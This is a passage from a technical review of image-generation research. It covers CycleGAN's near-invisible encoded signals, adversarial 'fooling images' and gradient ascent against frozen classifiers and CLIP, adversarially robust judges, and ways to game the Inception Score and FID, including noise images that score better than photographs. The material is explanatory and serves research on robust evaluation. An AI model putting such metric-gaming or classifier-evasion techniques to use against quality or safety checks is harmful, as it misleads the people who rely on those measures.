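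### CycleGAN's hidden signals

CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. In a standard example, a generator $F$ turns aerial photographs into street maps, and a generator $G$ turns maps into photographs. Each kind of image has its own discriminator. A further loss, called cycle consistency, penalizes the difference between a photograph $x$ and its reconstruction $G(F(x))$, so that the map has to correspond to the photograph.

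Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that CycleGAN reconstructed details such as the colour of a roof and the position of every tree almost perfectly from a street map, even though a street map doesn't normally contain this information. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared, although that part of the map looked plain grey. When they increased the contrast, they saw a fine pattern in the grey area that a real map lacked.

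They then tested whether $G$ used this pattern. Random noise with a standard deviation of about three brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. Smoother noise, which varied over two pixels or more, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint, high-frequency variation, not in the visible map.

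Chu and colleagues also added a tree to a photograph in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they applied both changes to the original map, $G$ produced a photograph with both trees. This is strong evidence that the pattern encodes particular details of the photograph and is not noise that happens to affect $G$.

The two kinds of loss explain why such a code would develop. Cycle consistency rewards any information that helps $G$ reconstruct the photograph, while the map discriminator penalizes visible departures from real maps, so a faint pattern can satisfy both. The discriminator trained throughout without eliminating the pattern, which fits the finding that discriminators give poor guidance about weak components of an image.

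Chu and colleagues compare the patterns to adversarial examples. They could make $G$ turn almost any map into a chosen photograph by optimizing a change to the map that was too small to see. The change needed shrank as CycleGAN trained, because $G$ was learning to respond to such patterns as $F$ learned to produce them. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit a network that was not trained to respond to them, but here $G$ and $F$ were trained to lower the same loss.

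The paper describes the model as hiding information and learning to "cheat". The experiments show that the information is there, that people can hardly see it, and that $G$ uses it, but not that the model aims to conceal it from anyone. The losses are enough to explain why it is faint. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel for the missing details, so that the visible image would not have to carry as many of them.

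## Images optimized directly against frozen classifiers and CLIP

In the CycleGAN experiments, Chu and colleagues could obtain almost any photograph by slightly changing the pixels of a map. The same technique can create an entire picture without a generator, by adjusting pixels until a trained network gives the picture a high score. The network's weights stay fixed, so the pictures show what a frozen judge rewards.

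### Gradient ascent on pixels

The method, gradient ascent, has five steps.

1. Start from a grey image, random noise or a photograph.
2. Choose a target. For an image classifier this is a class such as "starfish", and for a network that compares images with text it is a caption.
3. Compute the network's score $s(x)$ for that target, and the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel value.
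4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, $x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x s(x)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Cut off any values that a screen could not display.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, often a few hundred times.

A GAN's discriminator gives its generator the same kind of gradient that a frozen classifier or CLIP provides for optimizing an image directly. *Adversarial symmetric GANs* (2019) points out that people also use this gradient to make adversarial examples. A generator has to use the gradient to change weights that all its outputs share, whereas direct optimization can change each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224×224 colour image independently. Direct optimization works against any judge that has a gradient, including metrics such as FID.

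### Why meaningless images can score highly

Suppose a judge's score is a weighted sum of an image's 150,528 pixel values, and every weight is either 1 or −1. If each value randomly goes up or down by one brightness level, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 388, the square root of 150,528. If each value instead moves in the direction of its weight, the effects add up, and the score rises by 150,528. Both changes are too faint for people to notice, but the second has about 388 times the effect. Real networks respond to small changes roughly as a weighted sum would, so gradient ascent can raise the score a lot with a pattern too faint to see.

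Training gives a classifier little reason to reject such patterns, because it usually contains only real photographs. The classifier also has to divide its confidence among the classes it knows. It turns a raw score $r_k$ for each class into a probability,

$$p_k=\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}},$$

and these probabilities always add up to 1. With 1,000 classes, a class whose raw score is 16.1 above all the others gets a probability of 99.99%, whether or not the image shows anything.

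Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) demonstrated the problem early and on a large scale in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They produced "fooling images", which people cannot recognize but a classifier labels with near certainty. Besides gradient ascent, they used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps a new image if it scores higher for some class than any earlier one. They ran it against AlexNet, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, and a smaller network for handwritten digits.

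The digit network gave unrecognizable images a confidence of 99.99% within 50 rounds of evolution. AlexNet was harder to fool with images evolved pixel by pixel. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.6%, although 45 classes had an image that scored at least 99%. The median reached 88.1% after 5,000 rounds when the search instead evolved small formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position. These formulas tend to produce regular patterns.

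Many of these regular images contained some part of their target class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an image only needs the features that distinguish its class from the others. Many images also repeated one element, and the confidence usually fell a little when the researchers removed some copies. A real photograph would rarely contain so many copies, so AlexNet seems to have responded to parts of objects more than to their overall arrangement.

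The researchers also tested whether retraining would fix this. They added fooling images to the training data as an extra class, trained a new digit network, and ran evolution again. The new network recognized the old fooling images, but evolution found new ones, even after many repetitions. Pathak and Dufour found a similar pattern in GANs trained against successive classifiers. In both cases, the judge finished training on a fixed set of fakes before the next search began, so each search had a frozen judge to exploit. The result is evidence against occasional retraining, at least for small digit networks, but it is weaker evidence about retraining after every step.

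### CLIP and the effect of averaging

CLIP is a network from OpenAI that scores how well an image matches a text. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

$$s_{\text{CLIP}}(T,x)=\frac{\langle f_{\text{text}}(T),\,f_{\text{image}}(x)\rangle}{\lVert f_{\text{text}}(T)\rVert\;\lVert f_{\text{image}}(x)\rVert}.$$

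CLIP's training raises this score for an image and its own caption, and lowers it for the image and the other captions in the batch. Because the text can be anything, people can use CLIP as a judge for pictures that no fixed list of classes covers.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, showed how easily this judge fails. They applied the fast gradient sign method to a photograph, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the score:

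$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x s_{\text{CLIP}}(T,x)\big).$$

The new image looked almost identical to the original but matched the text much better according to CLIP.

They then restricted the search to images that BigGAN can generate, by optimizing the generator's input with its weights fixed. Starting from a picture of a dog, they raised the CLIP score for "A photo of a cat", but the picture remained a dog and only its colours changed slightly. Using a generator trained to produce realistic images kept the picture from turning into noise, but the optimization could still exploit CLIP through small changes within the generator's range.

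Liu and colleagues repaired much of this by changing the score. Their version, AugCLIP, is the average CLIP score over randomly altered copies of the image:

$$s_{\text{AugCLIP}}(T,x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[s_{\text{CLIP}}(T,x')\big].$$

Here $\pi$ generates copies with different colours, positions and sizes, or with a piece missing. The same gradient-sign attack had far less effect on AugCLIP, and the dog quickly turned into a white cat.

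Averaging helps because it can cancel rewards for patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, such as stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next. If a judge rewards such stripes at one position, shifting the image by one pixel swaps the light and dark stripes and turns the reward into an equal penalty, so the average gain over both positions is zero. A cat's ear looks almost the same after the shift, so its effect on the score barely changes. Liu and colleagues expected the alterations to leave CLIP's judgment of the content intact because CLIP was trained on images with varied colours and viewpoints.

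In this example, maximizing AugCLIP raised the ordinary CLIP score about as much as maximizing CLIP directly. The unconvincing dog and the convincing cat therefore both had high CLIP scores, and no one could tell from those scores alone which optimization had worked.

AugCLIP scores also fail to reflect some visible flaws. To make "An elephant on top of a roof", the researchers optimized two BigGAN images and pasted one onto the other. When they optimized AugCLIP alone, the result contained the right objects but had an obvious seam. Adding a separate measure of visual similarity between the two parts removed the seam, yet the two versions had similar AugCLIP scores.

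### Recognizable images from pixels alone

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, later used CLIP without a generator, optimizing pixels directly and randomly altering the image at each step. They penalized the overall size of the pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. They started with an image 64 pixels wide and enlarged it to 128 and later to 224, so the broad layout formed before there was room for fine detail. The images were recognizable and could show unusual combinations of ideas, such as a panda working as a mad scientist.

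These images contained things the prompts did not mention. For the prompt "A beautiful landscape", an automatic safety checker flagged sexual imagery in three separate attempts. The words with embeddings closest to the prompt were harmless, such as "scenic", but several of the words closest to the finished image were obscene. An image can therefore match a text well according to CLIP while also matching something quite different.

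Kazemi and colleagues also made 100 images for "A successful student in university", each from different random noise. A second CLIP model classified 98% of them as men. When the prompt specified the student's sex, more than 99% of the images matched it, so CLIP could represent successful female students too. Even a slight bias in the judge's scores can determine the content of nearly every image, as in mode collapse against a frozen discriminator.

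### Direct Ascent Synthesis

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) got recognizable images mainly by representing the image as a sum of pixel grids at different resolutions instead of a single grid. The grids ranged from 1×1, which sets one colour for the whole image, to 224×224, which gives full detail.

1. Create a grid $P_r$ of adjustable numbers at each resolution $r$.
2. Enlarge every grid to full size, add them all together, and squash the total into the range of valid pixel values:
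$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r \operatorname{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$
3. Make 32 copies of the image, shift each at random by up to 56 pixels in each direction, and add random noise. To leave room for the shifts, the method works on a canvas of 336×336 pixels and crops it at the end.
4. Score the copies against the text with three CLIP models that trained on different data, and average the gradients.
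5. Update all the grids at once, and repeat for 100 steps.

The text can also have several parts with different weights. Fort and Whitaker gave the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight because the images otherwise tended to show the requested content spelled out in letters. CLIP also responds to writing, so an image of the word "volcano" easily matches the text "volcano".

The researchers compared three versions of the method to find out which parts matter. Optimizing the pixels of a single full-resolution grid produced noise. Adding the shifts, the noise and the extra CLIP models brought some structure but no coherent picture. Only the full method, which also used grids at many resolutions, produced a recognizable scene. They report that a single CLIP model is enough and the other two improve quality only marginally, but that neither the multi-resolution grids nor the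 shifts and noise are sufficient alone.

A simplified calculation suggests why the grids make broad shapes grow much faster than fine noise. In a 7×7 grid, each number controls a block of 32×32 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients of 1,024 pixels. If brightening the whole block would raise the score, those gradients add up and the number changes about 1,024 times as much as a single pixel in the full-resolution grid. If half the pixels should become brighter and half darker, the gradients cancel and the number doesn't change.

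The multi-resolution method can still produce any image, since the 224×224 grid alone can form any picture. CLIP reduces 150,528 pixel values to an embedding of 512 numbers, so from any starting image there are at least 150,016 independent directions in which a very small change leaves the embedding practically unchanged. Noise images that get high scores from the frozen models still exist. The multi-resolution grids probably work by leading the optimizer to a recognizable, high-scoring image before it reaches a meaningless one.

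Fort and Whitaker conclude that networks trained only to recognize or compare images contain much of the knowledge needed to generate them. They suggest that adversarial examples may come from optimization that ignores the structure of natural images, rather than from a fundamental limitation of the networks. Their three-way comparison supports the first claim, because the grids contain no information about volcanoes or winter streets, so that content had to come from CLIP. But the grids, shifts and noise also add the general knowledge that broad shapes matter and that an object remains the same when it moves. A network that gives noise a high score is still unreliable for anyone who cannot control how the optimizer searches.

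Their claim that "seeds of generation are hidden in all discriminative models" is broader than their experiments support. They report that some CLIP models were particularly bad at generating images for no obvious reason, and that quality varied between runs and prompts. Their evidence is mainly example pictures. They also found that the generated pictures have a power spectrum like that of real photographs, but this is only weak evidence that the pictures look realistic. They acknowledge that nobody has a complete theory of why the method avoids adversarial patterns.

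### Pictures from inside a language model

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, used Direct Ascent Synthesis to study Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images. They asked at which layer the model starts to represent a word and a picture of the same thing similarly. For a word such as "Jupiter", they recorded the model's internal activity at one layer and subtracted the average for 100 other words. They then optimized an image until it produced similar activity at that layer. If the image looked like Jupiter, the model's representations of the word and the picture had something in common at that layer.

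The image might match only because of some quirk of Gemma, which is the usual problem with a frozen judge. The researchers therefore asked a different model, GPT-5, what each image showed, and told it the category, such as "animal" or "season". From images made at the first layer, GPT-5 recognized more than 50% of the animals, 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. Guessing among the four seasons would succeed about 25% of the time. GPT-5 recognized almost none of the famous people or nationalities at any layer. Without the category, it reliably recognized only the animals.

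Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that people would not easily recognize many of the images GPT-5 recognized, and that some images contained written words describing the concept instead of a picture of it. Recognition by a second network is useful evidence that an image does not depend on one network's quirks, but weaker evidence that a person would see anything in it, because Nguyen and colleagues had already found fooling images that two networks both classified with 99.99% confidence, including pairs of networks with different architectures.

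At layers 15 and 20 of Gemma, recognition fell sharply for nearly every category that had done well earlier. In another model, InternVL 3, recognition of animals did not drop this way. The same search method can thus produce recognizable images from one frozen network or layer and fail on another. A failure does not prove that the information is missing, because the optimization may have gone wrong.

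### Judges trained on adversarial examples

All these methods leave the judge as it is and make the search avoid its weaknesses. Adversarial training changes the judge before anyone optimizes against it. During training, an attack looks for the small change $\delta$ to each image that most increases the classifier's loss $\mathcal L$, and the classifier then learns from the altered image with its correct label $y$:

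$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L_w(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $w$ stands for the classifier's weights and $\varepsilon$ for the largest change the attack may make. Researchers call the resulting classifier robust.

A weighted sum again shows the effect. Suppose cats and dogs differ by $\mu_i$ in the average brightness of pixel $i$, and the judge separates them with the score $\sum_i w_i x_i$. An attack that changes every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the scores of cats and raise those of dogs by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$ each, so the remaining gap between the average scores is

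$$\sum_i\big(w_i\mu_i-2\varepsilon|w_i|\big).$$

A weight on pixel $i$ increases this gap only if $|\mu_i|$ exceeds $2\varepsilon$. The best judge therefore puts no weight on faint differences, and its gradient no longer points toward adding faint patterns.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a single frozen, robust classifier to generate images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They started each image as a blurry random sample from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the class's real photographs. They then used gradient ascent to raise the class score while keeping the image within a fixed distance of its starting point. The images were recognizable and varied, although the classifier correctly labeled only 45% of real photographs. The same network could also fill in missing parts of pictures and turn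 sketches of animals into more realistic images.

They compared the results with BigGAN's on the Inception Score, which rewards images that a fixed classifier labels with confidence, and on FID.

| Images | Inception Score, ImageNet (higher is better) | FID, ImageNet (lower is better) | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 331.9 | – | 11.2 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
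| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 | 7.5 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images had a better Inception Score than BigGAN's but a far worse FID. The images also differed slightly in size, which affects the Inception Score. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the mixed result to what each method optimizes. Their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often work on other networks too, so the network that computes the Inception Score labels them confidently. BigGAN's generator was trained to make its images indistinguishable from real ones, which FID measures more directly.

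A classifier is trained to identify what a picture shows, so it need not distinguish a realistic dog from an unrealistic but recognizable one. Robust training makes it respond to larger and more meaningful features, but these are still the features that separate one class from another. This training may even make the classifier less useful for removing faint flaws, such as the frequency artifacts in GAN images, because it makes the classifier less sensitive to differences of that size. One frozen classifier was therefore enough to produce recognizable images of 1,000 classes, but judging by the FID, realism seems to have required something else.

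Robustness also doesn't guarantee that the judge has learned the right features. In one attempt to turn horses into zebras, optimizing against one kind of robust classifier changed the background instead of the animal, because the classifier had learned to rely partly on backgrounds.

Later work uses robust classifiers alongside other models. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) steers a diffusion model with the gradient of a robust classifier. It reports that raising a class score this way adds meaningful features of the class, whereas using an ordinary classifier produces changes that people cannot see or interpret. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against weaker attacks to stay accurate. It cites a conjecture that adversarial training keeps the classifier's gradients closer to the surface on which natural images lie.

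### Robust versions of CLIP

The clearest comparison of ordinary and robust judges comes from Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They started with an existing CLIP model and trained its image encoder further so that attacks would no longer move its embeddings far. If $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one, the loss for an image $x$ is

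$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\lVert\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\rVert_2^2,$$

so the embedding of an attacked image should remain close to the original embedding of the clean one. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels out of 255.

They then ran gradient ascent from a noisy grey image against both the ordinary and the robust CLIP, without multi-resolution grids or altered copies. The search produced noise with the ordinary CLIP and recognizable paintings, people and scenes with the robust one. The search was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the judge. This is strong evidence that a frozen judge can guide an unrestricted search over pixels to meaningful images.

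The attacks used in training were small, but a grey starting image has to change a great deal to become a painting. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee good results over such distances, so the good results are an empirical finding. The images were also more realistic when optimized toward the embedding of a real photograph than toward that of a text. Croce and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP places images and texts in somewhat separate regions of its embedding space. A photograph's embedding may also contain more information about how the picture should look.

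They measured robustness in two further tests. In the first, the judge picks which of two images is more similar to a third, and is scored on how often its choice matches people's. In the second, it detects pornographic images by comparing them with labelled examples. The attacks could change pixel values by up to 4 levels in the first test and 8 in the second.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Under attack | Pornographic images recognized | Under attack |
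|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 92.2% | 75.0% |

Even without an attack, the robust version agreed with people slightly more often, which is unusual because robust networks are normally less accurate. These models did lose accuracy at ordinary classification. A quarter of the attacks on pornographic images also succeeded. On a second similarity dataset, attacks reduced the robust model's accuracy from 74.0% to 19.0%, and large enough changes reduced robustness to zero. A robust frozen judge can therefore withstand more optimization than an ordinary one, but stronger optimization still defeats it.

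Ordinary CLIP could also produce meaningful images with the averaging of altered copies, but the robust models gave clearly better ones under the same procedure. A more careful search and a more robust judge therefore appear to help independently.

### Discriminators trained on adversarial examples

If an ordinary classifier is so easy to exploit, a GAN's generator might exploit its discriminator in the same way. In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh (2018) argue that retraining alone is a poor defence, because the generator can easily find a new adversarial pattern whenever the discriminator learns to reject an old one. Their method uses an attack to alter each real image before giving it to the discriminator, which has to classify the image as real and identify its class. The generator trains as usual.

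They support this with a bound on how far the generator has to move. Suppose the discriminator currently scores the generator's outputs near 0, and the next update brings them near 1. If $L_D$ is the steepest slope of the discriminator's score and $L_G$ limits how strongly the generator's outputs respond to its weights $\theta$, then

$$1\approx D(G_{\text{new}}(z))-D(G_{\text{old}}(z))\;\le\;L_D\,L_G\,\lVert\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}}\rVert.$$

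The weights must therefore move by at least $1/(L_DL_G)$. A steep discriminator makes this minimum tiny, so the generator can succeed with a change that hardly improves its images. Liu and Hsieh infer that a steep discriminator slows training. The bound permits such small moves but does not show that the generator makes them, so their inference depends on their experiments.

Those experiments used 143 ImageNet classes at widths of 64 and 128 pixels. Adversarial training made the GAN converge three to seven times as fast, and the full method reached a higher Inception Score than SN-GAN, a strong model at the time. Liu and Hsieh had also improved the loss for class labels, but they tested the two changes separately and found that each helped. Using the Inception Score is a weakness, since Santurkar and colleagues showed that images can score very well on it and still have a poor FID.

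*Adversarial symmetric GANs* extends the idea by training the discriminator on altered versions of both real and generated images. It reports that an ordinary discriminator's gradient contains a lot of imperceptible noise, which can mislead the generator and make training unstable.

Adversarial training is closely related to the gradient penalties that keep GAN training from circling. For small $\varepsilon$, the worst change of size $\varepsilon$ to an image raises the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the size of the loss's gradient, so training on that change penalizes large gradients around the training images. Liu and Hsieh prefer adversarial training to spectral normalization, which may restrict the discriminator too much.

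Both methods keep updating the discriminator throughout training, so they do not test whether a robust discriminator could replace retraining. The earlier experiment with frozen SN-GAN discriminators gives some reason to doubt that one could, because according to Liu and Hsieh, spectral normalization also makes a discriminator more robust to small changes.

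## How Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance can be gamed

Many of the results so far depend on two automatic measures of image quality, the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Both pass images through Inception, a frozen classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Researchers keep the architectures, losses and training lengths that improve these numbers, which somewhat favors generators whose images score well under Inception, even when no generator receives a gradient from it.

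### What the Inception Score rewards

Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception Score in the same paper as minibatch discrimination. For each generated image $x$, Inception gives a probability $p(y\mid x)$ to every class $y$. The average of these probabilities over all the generated images is $p(y)$, the overall mix of classes. The score is

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big),$$

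and higher is better. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is large when the prediction for a single image differs strongly from the overall mix. A generator therefore scores well if Inception is confident about each image and the images are spread evenly over the classes. With 1,000 classes the exponent cannot exceed $\log 1000$, so the highest possible score is 1,000.

A generator can reach the maximum Inception Score with only 1,000 different images, one for each class, if the Inception network assigns each image to its class with probability 1. Then $p(y)$ is 1/1,000 for every class, and the KL divergence between $p(y\mid x)$ and $p(y)$ is $\log 1000$ for every image. Barratt and Sharma pointed out this weakness in *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018). The images need not look realistic, because the formula does not involve any real images. Repeating the same 1,000 images, which is mode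 collapse within each class, does not lower the score either.

The Inception Score can be high even when Inception assigns each image's class a probability below 100%. If that probability is 99% and the rest is spread evenly over the other classes, the score is 882. At 90%, it is 362. Both are higher than the 232 that *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports for real validation photographs.

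Yang and colleagues also tested how high a generator could raise its Inception Score when trained on Inception-based scores, with a learning rate 100 times their usual one. The score reached 660, but the images had clear artifacts and unnatural colours. FID also improved, from 3.31 to 2.09, so neither metric reflected the damage.

### What FID compares

FID does use real images. For each image, it takes the 2,048 numbers, or features, that Inception computes just before its class scores. It then summarizes the real and the generated set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their features:

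$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big).$$

Here $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. The first term compares the average features, and the second compares how much the features vary and which ones vary together. The formula gives the squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussian distributions with these means and covariances.

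FID scores a whole set of images, so it does not reward a generator for collapsing onto one output, whereas a frozen discriminator can. If every generated image were the same, the covariance of their features would be zero, and the FID would be at least $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_r)$, the total variance of the real features. Although Inception is frozen, an image's effect on FID depends on the generator's other images, as does its score from a discriminator that keeps training.

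However, very different sets can share a mean and covariance. With a single feature, FID reduces to

$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real feature follows a standard normal distribution, and the generator produces only the values −1 and +1, equally often. Both distributions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the distance is zero. Yet 68% of the real values lie between −1 and +1, where the generator produces nothing. The squared Wasserstein distance between the actual distributions is about 0.40.

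Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, proves that for any feature distribution with nonzero variance, a different distribution has the same mean and covariance, and therefore an FID of zero. If the real features are not Gaussian, a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is one example. If they are Gaussian, an example can be built by using a two-point distribution with the same mean and variance along each of the independent directions in which they vary. The proof does not establish whether anyone can find images that produce the matching features.

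### Lowering FID by choosing among existing images

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) lowered FID without creating any new kinds of image. They observed that Inception's features are only one linear layer away from its class scores, so FID mostly compares how often real and generated images resemble various ImageNet classes. ImageNet has no "person" or "face" class. In generated face images, they found that the areas affecting FID most were usually outside the face, where Inception detected things like seat belts and bow ties.

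They then tested how much FID would fall if generated images only matched the real ones in these respects.

1. Generate 250,000 images with StyleGAN2 and record their Inception features.
2. Give each image an adjustable weight, and use gradient descent on the weights to minimize the FID of the weighted set. The generator stays the same.
3. Draw 50,000 images, using the weights as probabilities.

They also calculated Fréchet distances using CLIP, the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, and SwAV, a network that learned from images without class labels.

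| Images | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | Change with ResNet-50 | Change with SwAV | Change with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −37% | −13% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −42% | −9% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −33% | −10% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −39% | −17% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −17% | −6% | −5% |

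Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found no clear improvement in the selected images, although people would expect to see a difference immediately if a new model reduced FID by 60%. Among the faces, the tenth of images with the largest weights and the tenth with the smallest both contained realistic pictures and pictures with obvious artifacts, in roughly equal proportions. The images may have improved slightly, since there were small improvements under CLIP, but most of the reduction in FID came from differences that people can't see.

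Matching only the share of images in each top class had a much smaller effect, lowering the FID of the faces from 5.30 to 4.70. Most of the larger reduction came from matching which of the few most likely classes appeared in the same image.

FID can also be gamed by accident. Projected FastGAN's discriminator uses features from a network trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared a version of it with a StyleGAN2 that had similar FID and variety. Projected FastGAN produced distorted faces much more often, and an earlier study had found that people preferred StyleGAN2's faces. StyleGAN2 also scored better on the CLIP-based distance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues believe that the pretrained discriminator led the generator to reproduce the ImageNet-like details of the photographs more closely than the faces. If so, FID is a less reliable test of generators trained against discriminators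 that use ImageNet features.

### Noise images that score better than photographs

Choosing among existing images is a weak form of optimization. Chen instead optimized the pixels of 512 small images, starting from noise, until the mean and covariance of their features approached those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID fell to 24.7, while a separate set of 512 real photographs scored 58.6 against the same reference. When Chen repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, the optimized images scored 31.1 and the real ones 76.0.

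Two sets of real photographs should have an FID near zero. The value of 58.6 comes almost entirely from the small number of images. Inception has 2,048 features, but across 512 images those features can vary in at most 511 independent directions. A second sample varies in a different set of directions, which raises the FID.

An extreme case with two images per set shows how strong the effect can be. Each set then varies in only one direction. If both have variance $a$ and the angle between the two directions is $\theta$, the second term of FID is

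$$2a\,(1-|\cos\theta|).$$

For two random directions among 2,048 features, $|\cos\theta|$ is about 0.02 on average, so the term is about 98% of its maximum even though both pairs came from the same distribution. Using more images reduces the problem. In Chen's tests on CIFAR-10 features, the FID between two real sets fell from 24.3 with 2,000 images each to 1.99 with 25,000. Standard evaluations use 50,000 generated images.

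The small samples make the noise images look better than they would in a fair comparison, because the noise images were optimized to match one particular reference set, including its chance variation, and the other photographs were not. Chen's two figures don't determine how the noise images would score against new photographs. The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, so the FID between the noise images and the second set of photographs could be anywhere from about 7 to 159.

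Another of Chen's experiments avoids this problem by using only features. Chen constructed a distribution with two clusters and the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features, and drew new samples from it for each comparison. Its FID was 24.5 with 2,000 samples and 2.00 with 25,000, almost identical to the values for real features. A larger sample reduces the random error in FID, but FID still cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and covariance. These experiments did not test whether someone could produce 50,000 noise images with a very low FID against new photographs.

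### A test that uses more than means and covariances

Chen proposes a replacement called ZID, which pools real and generated images and measures how similar each image is to others in its own set. It measures this similarity between features in three ways. One depends on how the pairs rank by similarity, and the other two use Gaussian kernels, which give less weight to pairs that are farther apart. One kernel is broad, and the other responds mainly to unusually close pairs.

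For each measure, ZID adds up the similarities among the real images and, separately, among the generated ones. With sets of equal size, it then takes the sum and the difference of the two totals. If the generated images differ from the real ones in their average features, both totals tend to be higher than they would be for randomly mixed sets, which raises the sum. If the generated images are too alike, their total rises relative to that of the real images, which changes the difference. The three measures give six numbers, which ZID combines so that one extreme value is enough for a high score.

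ZID checks whether a score could be due to chance by shuffling the labels "real" and "generated" many times and recalculating the score each time. In the test with noise images, the separate set of photographs scored 0.86, and about a third of the shuffles scored at least as high. The noise images scored 17.2, higher than all 499 shuffles. Chen warns that this comparison does not give a proper significance level, because the noise images had been optimized to match the same reference.

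Chen also altered real features in eight controlled ways, such as shifting their average or reducing their variety, and compared samples of 200. ZID detected every kind of change in at least 70% of trials. Twelve other measures each had a detection rate of 8% or lower for at least one kind of change. In a separate test that reduced variety by different amounts, FID gave the more collapsed sample the worse score in only 27% of comparisons, while ZID did so in all of them.

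Some measures were better at particular tasks. Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a common alternative to FID, was better at detecting a shift in the average, and FID was better at detecting missing classes. With 5,000 faces from StyleGAN2, FID also correctly ranked samples as their variety fell. ZID therefore seems most useful when nobody knows what kind of error to expect. It detected the noise images, which were optimized for FID, but this doesn't show that it would withstand an optimizer that targeted ZID itself.

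### Training generators to lower FID

In *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020) trained generators to lower FID and got mixed results, not simply the kind of noise that can get a good FID. They added the FID of each batch to the generator's loss while the discriminator trained as usual. FID on separate validation images improved from 21.8 to 11.5 for an SNGAN on CIFAR-10, from 15.7 to 11.0 for a DCGAN on celebrity faces, and from 129.5 to 97.6 for a third GAN on ImageNet.

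Mathiasen and Hvilshøj then removed the SNGAN's discriminator after 1,000 steps and continued training with FID alone. The generator began to produce unrealistic artifacts. Training on FID had similar results with Glow, a generative model that has no discriminator. They suggest that a discriminator detects and penalizes such artifacts. The evidence consists of example images, but these are what we would expect if a discriminator that keeps training caught some flaws that FID's fixed Inception network misses.

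In another experiment, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj discarded a trained BigGAN's discriminator and adjusted the first two layers of its generator to lower FID, which improved images. A bird without a beak gained something like a beak in every repetition. A dog without a head gained features such as ears and eyes, although some of the dogs ended up with two heads. FID's first term compares only averages over all the images, so an extra head on one dog can make up for a missing head on another. The covariance term may discourage this, but evidently didn't always prevent it.

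Yang and colleagues made this kind of training work on a larger scale. A batch of 1,024 images is too small for a reliable covariance of 2,048 features. They therefore kept moving averages of the feature mean $\mu$ and of the second moments $M$ (the average products of pairs of features), and calculated the covariance from these:

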